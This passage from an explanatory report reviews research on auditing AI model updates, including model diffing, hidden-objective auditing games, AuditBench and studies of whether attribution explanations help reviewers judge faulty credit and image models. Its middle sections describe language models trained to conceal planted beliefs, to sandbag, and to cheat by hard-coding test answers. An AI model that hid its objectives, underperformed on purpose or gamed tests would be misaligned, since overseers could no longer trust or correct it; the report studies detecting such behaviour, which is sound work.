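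At each position in a passage, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the two versions, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. By default it uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 lists. If "insurance" appears in 4,000 of them, including lists from passages about football, version B has acquired a general leaning towards the word. The method can detect this leaning even if the model never writes the word, because a token's score can rise a lot and still be too low for the token to be chosen. The method works only if both versions divide text into the same tokens. It also requires the scores, so a lender that rents its model would need the supplier to disclose them.

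Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation-difference method at every level of dilution, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and agents given its results earned higher grades. This only partly answers the objection. The comparison used a single small model trained on false facts about cakes, and it used the weaker of Minder and colleagues' two methods for converting an average difference into tokens. The diluted model still had only one planted topic.

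*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides a harder case. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal these beliefs. On an open copy of this model, one pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Changing the text helped to reveal other beliefs. Multilingual passages, for instance, produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

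Kocher and colleagues made these matches with the list of beliefs in front of them. A reviewer without it would see "Kotlin", a programming language, but could not infer the belief that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code. She would also have to sort through tokens such as "for", "in" and "to", which appeared among the top 52. Dilution added another distraction by often raising the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because the added web text contained them. For updates that cover several topics, Kocher and colleagues can group tokens that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, this separated the two subjects fairly well, and a third group consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents.

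The choice of test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) used up to seven training recipes to give small models the same three quirks. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models with a tool that converts one model's activations into tokens. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Careless training may therefore make a behaviour harder to detect as well as easier.

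Researchers disagree about how to make test models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, because some models trained that way became worse at ordinary conversation. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Neither approach reproduces an update with dozens of unplanned effects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

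### Automated and human auditors

The auditors in these experiments were mostly language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of automated auditors with and without interpretability tools, in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

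With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. It needed no access to the target model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points for the models trained most strongly against confession. These tools examined one model at a time, so the results do not directly measure the value of comparing two versions.

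They do show that finding a clue is easier than understanding it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. The reviewer with "Kotlin" on her list could make the same mistake.

There is much less evidence about human auditors. Marks and colleagues built their model for a blind auditing game. Its hidden objective was to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, and four teams investigated it without knowing this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective, and Kocher and colleagues add that tens of hours of researchers' time were not enough for every team to succeed. People can therefore uncover an objective that a model has learned to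 conceal, but we can't tell from the game how much any one tool contributed, because the teams differed in skill and nobody could replay the game without the tool once they knew the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could spot models that underperform on purpose. It has the same limitation, since it had only one team of auditors and could not estimate a detection rate. Several interpretability techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues rightly do not count this as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game. They still consider people better than automated agents at detection.

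Unlike the lender, the human auditors were specialists with hours or days to spend on one model, and they did not have to approve or reject an update. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm over a sound change. A reviewer who receives a list of suspicious tokens every month needs to know that rate.

### A diffing entry in the report

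For the lender's assistant, an entry might read: "On 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, version B gives higher scores than version A to words about payment insurance. Strengthening a feature that is active on insurance sales talk makes version B recommend payment insurance in answers to unrelated questions. Neither effect appeared in two harmless retrainings of version A."

The accompanying check should measure what borrowers would see without steering. The lender could ask both versions, and the retrained copies of version A, 500 real questions that do not mention insurance. Staff would then count the insurance recommendations without knowing which version wrote each answer. If version B recommends insurance in 60 answers and each of the others does so in about five, the reviewer has a reason to reject version B that does not depend on interpreting a feature. If the counts are similar,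 the entry should stay in the report as an unconfirmed lead, because the 500 questions may not include any that trigger the behavior.

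## Do attributions help reviewers find a faulty model?

Even if the lender's risk manager has no reason to doubt the attribution difference for version B, she still has to use its five numbers to judge the model. Researchers have studied similar tasks since at least 2016, asking people to judge a whole model instead of its advice on a single case. These experiments are closer to reviewing a model change than most research on explanations is. But most are several years old and use photographs, and only one had people choose between two versions of a model.

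### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known result is encouraging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, an attribution method that approximates a model's behaviour near a single case with a much simpler model. To test it, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label any picture with snow or a light area at the bottom as a wolf, regardless of the animal. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation or a shortcut, because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

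Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

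These changes are large, but the explanations may not have caused all of the improvement. Every student answered before and after seeing the explanations, and no comparison group answered twice without them. Twelve students had already suspected the snow from the predictions alone, and others might have done so with more time. No student judged a sound classifier, so the explanations may simply have made the students more suspicious of any model. Snow is also an unusually easy fault to recognise, because anyone can see it and knows that it doesn't determine whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.

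### Choosing between two versions

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the lender's decision. It compared two versions of a classifier that told online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was trained on the original posts, including header lines and authors' names that happened to reveal the answer. The second was trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues. On held-out posts from the same collection, the first version scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. A reviewer who relied on test accuracy would have approved the worse version, as the lender's test data would lead the risk manager to do.

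Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw both versions' explanations side by side, for at most six posts and with at most six words per explanation, and chose the version they expected to work better in the real world. The experiment tried two explanation methods and two ways of selecting the posts, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at picking the better version in all four combinations. They did much better when software selected posts that together covered the most important words than when it selected posts at random, which suggests that a justification report should choose its examples carefully.

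In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

This is good evidence that attributions can help people without technical training choose between version A and version B, although it lacks a comparison with people choosing without an explanation. The fault was also one that attributions make easy to recognise. Anyone can see that an author's name should not decide whether a post is about Christianity, but a risk manager can't dismiss a postcode so quickly, because where people live may be a sound predictor of default.

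### Noticing a fault without acting on it

Later tests added sound models for comparison and found worse results. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported machine learning experience. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breed and an attribution map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the prediction, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

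The researchers compared a sound model with three faulty set-ups: a model trained on random labels, a model whose final layer had been replaced with random weights, and the sound model applied to breeds it had not seen in training. Participants rejected all three faulty set-ups, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong and seldom because of the attribution maps.

The remaining model had a shortcut like the snow. In its training pictures, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. Most participants said that the maps for this model did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Even so, they did not reject it as firmly as they rejected the others, and some still recommended selling it. Their average ratings also depended on which of three attribution methods had produced the maps:

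| Attribution method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the sound model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the faulty one slightly higher when they saw integrated gradients. The models were the same for each method, so a lender's choice of attribution software could affect whether its reviewer approves a change.

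The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped or hurt. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that people may have relied on the predicted breeds because they know about dogs. The risk manager, by contrast, can't tell at a glance that an applicant's 13% chance of default is wrong, so she would probably pay more attention to the attributions, which could help or mislead her.

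### Confirming a fault and discovering one

Suppose a colleague warns the risk manager that version B may be marking down people from poor areas. She looks up the attribution difference for postcode and finds 0.8, well above the 0.3 that ordinary retraining produces. This confirms that version B relies more on postcode, as her colleague suspected. The check was easy because she knew which number to look at and what value would worry her.

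Without the warning, she would see the same 0.8 in a list of five numbers. To discover the fault, she would have to decide for herself that the 0.8 might signal one, when a factory closure could explain it just as well. With only five inputs, she is unlikely to overlook the postcode, but she could easily explain it away.

Some tests of explanations assume that reviewers can easily recognise a meaningless input. Before recruiting any people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a reviewer choosing between two models, some of whose inputs were meaningless. The simulated reviewer had a list of these inputs, so it recognised one whenever an explanation mentioned it. It did well with LIME's explanations, but a human reviewer would not have that list.

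Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the two situations separately. Of their 200 participants, about half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants judged sound dog-breed classifiers and ones that relied on a planted visual signal, and rated on the same five-point scale whether they would recommend each for use. Some saw no explanation. Others saw attribution maps, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on an idea that somebody has defined in advance, such as stripes. The median ratings were:

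| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models conclusively, and that only concept scores did so for participants who had been warned. That is a fair reading, but it understates one result. Unwarned participants with no explanation gave both sound and faulty models a median rating of 4, while those with attribution maps or concept scores gave the faulty ones a 3. A rating of 3 might be useful if it prompted a reviewer to order more tests, which the participants could not do. The medians also look rather noisy. Participants who had a warning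 but no explanation rated the faulty models higher than the sound ones, and it is hard to see why.

Showing people influential training pictures did not help them tell faulty models from sound ones. It lowered their ratings of the sound models as much as their ratings of the faulty ones, so they became more cautious but no more accurate.

The researchers also examined the maps by computer, using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training pictures for one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but did not reliably reveal the blurred background, which is much less conspicuous.

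The maps also produced false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that puts all the weight on the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For dog pictures with a tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method. The sound model's maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81, although it did not use the tag. A reviewer would therefore have learned very little from seeing the tag highlighted. The lender can avoid this error by calculating attributions with fixed replacement values, which give an unused input a score of zero.

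The study's practical advice is to confirm a suspicion on cases that contain the suspected signal. If the risk manager wants to know whether version B still uses missed payments, she should look at applicants who have missed payments and whose records predate the file change in March.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation by how well they can reveal a shortcut that nobody has named beforehand, and argues that some may be effective. A high score would mean that the explanation contains the necessary information, but it would not guarantee that reviewers reject a faulty model, because the 2020 study showed that people can notice something odd in an explanation and still not reject the model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from current tests might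 not carry over to real situations, and calls for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models.

### Professional users and transparent models

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) studied how data scientists use two tools for understanding models. One was the SHAP software package, and the other builds generalised additive models, which are simple enough to display because they add up a separate curve for each input. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, watched 11 others try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more. Jude (2020), summarising the paper, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. The study does not show how they would have done without either tool. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution if a lender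 plans to have a data scientist read the attributions for the risk manager.

Attributions only approximate a model, but seeing the model itself may not help people find its faults either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants used a simple model of house prices. The model worked in the same way for everyone, but only some people could see how it calculated its predictions. The number of inputs also varied. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them, and they were worse at spotting and correcting badly wrong predictions, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

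The participants were judging individual prices, so the result applies only partly to someone who reviews a whole model. It still matters for report design, because an inaccurate explanation cannot have caused the problem. If extra detail can distract people from an obvious error, a complete table of attributions might distract the risk manager from the one strange fact about the March records.

### Attributions that misdescribe the model

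Many attributions do not describe the model correctly. Researchers can test this by damaging a model on purpose and seeing whether its explanations change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such tests in 2018 and called them "sanity checks". In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) summarise the finding that attribution maps can look much the same even after someone has randomised the model's weights or shuffled its training labels.

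Adebayo and colleagues (2020) repeated the first of these checks on a large image classifier, replacing its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. Guided backpropagation and similar methods produced nearly the same maps even after the higher layers were randomized. These methods work backwards through the network under modified rules, and their maps depend mostly on its early layers. A reviewer who compared the maps from before and after the damage would conclude that little had changed. Occlusion and SHAP are safer in this respect because they work from the model's outputs.

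The researchers also trained a classifier after giving 10% of its pictures the wrong label. For a mislabelled picture, the attribution maps looked much like those from a model that had learned the correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. The maps would therefore be little help in finding bad training records. The lender has roughly this problem, although its errors are in an input rather than in the labels.

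The researchers also compared attribution maps of clothing pictures from a model trained on clothing with maps from models trained on something else, such as handwritten digits. Many of the maps looked alike, but for most methods their rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated. A reviewer can miss a large difference when comparing two maps by eye, so a justification report should give the difference as numbers.

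Different methods can also give different results for the same model, as occlusion and Shapley values did for the product of two inputs. The risk manager can't tell from a bar chart which result she has, and she can't rely on research rankings to choose a method. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of three methods for explaining image classifiers. Which method came out best depended on whether they were judged by users' ratings, users' performance on test tasks or computed measures of quality.

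### How accurate does an explanation need to be?

Until recently, experiments on faithfulness mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared real methods that also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness alone, in steps. They showed 200 university graduates line graphs that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each graph contained a short peak for class A or a short dip for class B, randomly placed among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured overlay like an attribution map showed which part of the line had decided the class, but not whether that part was a peak or a dip.

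One group saw the overlay in the right place, and the others saw it shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. Participants first predicted the system's answer 20 times, learning the correct answer after each prediction. They then made 20 more predictions without feedback, a test of forward simulation in which guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the system used.

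| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and their accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy averaged 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy therefore seems to start falling somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness. Below 70%, a worse explanation makes little further difference because people are already close to guessing.

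Participants varied more than the averages suggest. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Baer and colleagues could not tell why fully correct explanations helped some people so much more than others. The format may have been part of the difficulty, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured overlay and not the line beneath it.

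People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The 70% group did little better than chance, yet 40% of them agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct explanations. Even among the 23 high scorers, only 12 could name the right pattern. A lender would therefore learn little about whether its risk manager understood the attributions by asking her if they were clear.

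The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a misplaced overlay is worse than none. Participants didn't approve or reject anything, and the graphs they saw were meaningless by design, whereas the risk manager knows what a missed payment is. The supposed AI system was also always right. A reviewer more often needs to know what people do with an accurate description of a model that has learned something false, which Baer and colleagues propose as a future study.

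### Better methods and causal checks

One could reply that these experiments mostly tested early methods, which show what parts of an input influence a model's output and leave the viewer to work out whether anything is wrong. Newer software can do some of that work by looking for shortcuts and testing whether a model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for models that classify text.

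One of the tasks they studied is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" appears disproportionately often in contradictions. That alone doesn't show that a model trained on the data relies on the word. UNMASK investigates in three steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
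2. The software keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the software measures how the classifier's output changes.

For each pattern, the effect is:

effect = average of [*p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)]

Here *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern. If removing the pattern clearly lowers this probability, the classifier was using it. The software confirmed nine of ten patterns in a classifier built on the language model BERT, but only six in one built on RoBERTa, a related model. Both had learned from the same data, so this check could reveal a shortcut that only one version of a model uses. In a test on sentiment classifiers, the software found no pattern that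 the models relied on.

The lender could easily run the third step. It would take applicants from before March with two missed payments, change the two to zero and compare how far each version's estimate moved. If version A's estimate dropped sharply and version B's barely changed, the risk manager would know, without interpreting an attribution, that version B largely ignores missed payments. The first step would be harder to adapt. UNMASK requires patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, which works for the word "never" because a contradiction doesn't depend on it. Default doesn't logically depend on a postcode either, yet a lender may have good reason to use one. Somebody who knows the local economy would still have to decide which patterns are faults.

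Explanations can also help software repair a model after someone has found the fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers that had learned shortcuts from scarce and heavily skewed data. Methods that used explanations generally beat those that did not. The most consistent method generates altered pictures that would change the classifier's answer and adds them to the training data. But discovering the fault was again harder than acting on a known one. Many of the methods need to know which training pictures contain the shortcut. To find these pictures automatically, the study used a tool that groups pictures with similar attribution maps, and it performed poorly when the shortcut was complex or few pictures lacked it.

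Training feature attribution, which Bacha and George developed for image classifiers, may be the method closest to the lender's problem. An ordinary attribution map highlights part of the picture that a model is classifying. Their method also tries to trace the prediction back to the training data. It scores each training picture by whether a small change to the weights that improved the model's answer on that picture would also improve its answer on the new one. It then identifies which pixels of the training picture affect the score. To check the results, Bacha and George masked parts of training pictures and retrained the model. They report that the method exposed shortcuts that ordinary attribution missed.

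A version of training feature attribution for credit data might trace the refusal of the woman who applied in April to recent training records, and to the field for missed payments in those records. That would lead the risk manager towards the faulty file, but she would still have to notice that the zeros in that field were wrong. Of these four recent papers, only the one by Baer and colleagues presents an experiment with people among its main contributions. The closest human evidence on this method comes from a 2022 study, in which participants who saw influential training pictures did not distinguish sound models from faulty ones. But they saw whole pictures, without the highlighted regions that training feature attribution would add.

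## Do explanations improve human decisions on average?

The best available estimate of how adding an explanation affects decisions comes from the pooled results of experiments in which people decided individual cases with an AI system's advice.

### The standard experiment

Researchers randomly divide people into three groups and give everyone the same cases, such as 50 old loan applications with known outcomes. The unaided group predicts who repaid using only the applications. The prediction group also sees an AI system's prediction for each applicant, and the explanation group sees the same prediction with an explanation, such as a feature attribution.

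Suppose the unaided group is right 65% of the time, the prediction group 75% and the explanation group 76%. The explanation added one percentage point of accuracy, because the prediction group gained 10 points without it. Anyone who compared the explanation group only with the unaided group could report that "explainable AI" improved accuracy by 11 points.

Even the comparison with the prediction group can overstate how much explanations help. If the AI alone is right 80% of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, including a persuasive explanation with no useful content. The lender would also do better using the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people did better with explained advice, and in all eight the AI alone did better still. In one, people trying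 to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Another was about predicting loan defaults.

### Pooling the experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest synthesis described here that isolates the effect of explanations (XAI stands for explainable AI). It covers 33 studies from 27 articles. Haag included only studies in which separate groups made decisions with a right and a wrong answer, and in which people saw the explanation while deciding, and excluded tests of forward simulation.

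Some tasks are harder than others, so a gain of one percentage point doesn't mean the same thing in every study. Haag therefore used a common unit, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups by the amount that individuals' scores typically vary:

*g* ≈ (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of individual accuracy

The full formula includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the hypothetical improvement from 75% to 76% gives a *g* of 0.1. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

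| Explained predictions compared with | Participants | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Heterogeneity (*I*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI support without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

*I*² is the share of variation between results that sampling error doesn't account for. The high figure in the top row means that the benefit of having AI support at all varies greatly between settings.

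The bottom row shows how much explanations add. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.09 is a difference of 0.9 percentage points. If scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100. A study with 100 people in each group would detect an effect this small only about one time in ten, which may be one reason individual studies seem to contradict each other.

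A few unusual results cause most of the variation in the bottom row. When Haag removed the five most extreme, the average barely changed, to 0.10, and *I*² fell to 15%. In one of the studies he included, which is close to the lender's business, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers, with an AI system's predictions of who would repay. According to Haag's summary, attributions changed how participants weighed the borrowers' characteristics, and sometimes led them to accept wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the predictions.

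Studies with a higher risk of bias also found larger effects. Haag rated each study for this risk, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. Often, the article didn't explain how people were assigned to groups, or the researchers excluded participants after assigning them. Compared with AI support alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in the studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which now includes zero. Haag was also fairly lenient, because he still rated a study as low risk if its only flaw was the lack of a published analysis plan. The true average is therefore probably below 0.09.

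He found no significant difference between types of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Average *g* over AI support alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The table gives the lender little reason to prefer one type of explanation over another. Only the interval for attributions excludes zero, but the other two are so wide that they include the attributions' result, so those types may work just as well.

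Haag's analysis has two limitations that matter for a justification report. Some of the studies without explanations showed only a prediction, while others also showed how confident the AI system was, and an explanation may add less when people already have a confidence score. He also measured only overall accuracy, so an average effect near zero could mean that explanations change nothing, or that they lead people to accept more correct advice and more wrong advice.

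### What other syntheses found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, all reporting online studies. It found that explanations had an average effect of 0.07 compared with AI support alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's first meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 articles and found an average effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The estimate has hardly changed as the evidence has grown, but many of the same studies appear in more than one of these analyses, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

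Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true effect in a new, similar study. It runs from −0.59 to 0.74. This range is more useful than the average to an organisation considering explanations, because the effect in its own setting could be a fairly large benefit or a fairly large harm.

They also found that on tasks with text, people who had explained predictions did much better than unaided people, with an effect of 0.72. On tasks with tables of data, like the lender's five facts about each applicant, the prediction and explanation together made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.01. Only two articles used tables, mostly to predict how criminal defendants would behave, so this result may not apply to credit.

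In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied the broader question of whether people working with AI do better than the better of the two would alone. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when the task was to choose between fixed options, as when a reviewer approves or rejects a change.

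Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI system made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. Their analysis and Haag's point in the same direction, but theirs is weaker evidence about explanations because it compares results from experiments that also differed in other ways, while Haag's main comparison is between groups in the same study.

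What did matter was who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
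|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In a model review, "AI alone" would mean basing the decision only on the automatic tests. If the risk manager is worse than the tests at telling sound changes from faulty ones, her involvement could lower the number of correct decisions, whatever the report contains. She has the best chance of improving on the tests when she has information they don't take into account, such as that the credit bureau changed its file format in March.

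### One experiment in detail

The averages don't show how people respond to good and bad advice. Bansal, who also led the 2019 study of updates that make people and AI less accurate together, studied those responses using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Copying all its answers would not be the best strategy, and people had a real chance to correct its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, people earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the AI. They learned after each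 answer whether it was right.

About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw one of several explanations. For the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, which the software identified with LIME. For the law questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by a person because no software could produce a reasonable one at the time. The approximate accuracy in each case was:

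| Task | AI alone | Person alone | With answer and confidence | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Law questions | 65% | 58% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further on any task.

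On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw the explanation were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the totals don't show. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those with only the confidence score.

An invented example shows how such a shift can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI gives 84 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. With only a confidence score, a participant accepts 78 of the correct answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 88 correct decisions. With an explanation, she accepts 80 of the correct answers but rejects only 8 of the wrong ones, which again makes 88. The explanation has done no harm if accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a correct one, but it has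 made matters worse if each wrong acceptance puts a faulty credit model into use.

Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this. One version of the explanation also presented the case for the second most likely answer, and another did so only when the AI's confidence was low. This adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, as intended, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Replacing the software's highlighting with phrases chosen by a person didn't help either, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

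On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive explanations with human-chosen phrases said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

### How far the results apply to approving a model change

In a model review, the proposal to adopt version B corresponds to the AI's advice, the test results roughly to the confidence score, and the attribution difference to the explanation. The question is whether the risk manager decides better with the test results and the attribution difference than with the test results alone. The pooled studies cover decisions on single cases, and her situation differs from the ones studied in ways that could make explanations more or less useful.

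| The reviewer's situation | Why an explanation might help her more | Why it might help her less |
|---|---|---|
| One important decision a month, not dozens of small ones in a row | She has good reason to read it carefully | She gets little practice and learns the outcome months later |
| Professional knowledge of lending | She may see that a change in the model is implausible | She can more easily think of a good reason for it |
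| An afternoon, not 17 seconds per review | She can look into anything odd | A longer report contains more that she could misread or overlook |
| Permission to order more tests | The explanation only has to suggest the right test | A reassuring explanation may persuade her not to order one |
| A whole model to judge, not one case | A pattern across thousands of applicants may be easier to interpret than one prediction | She can't work out the right answer for herself, as people can by reading a beer review |

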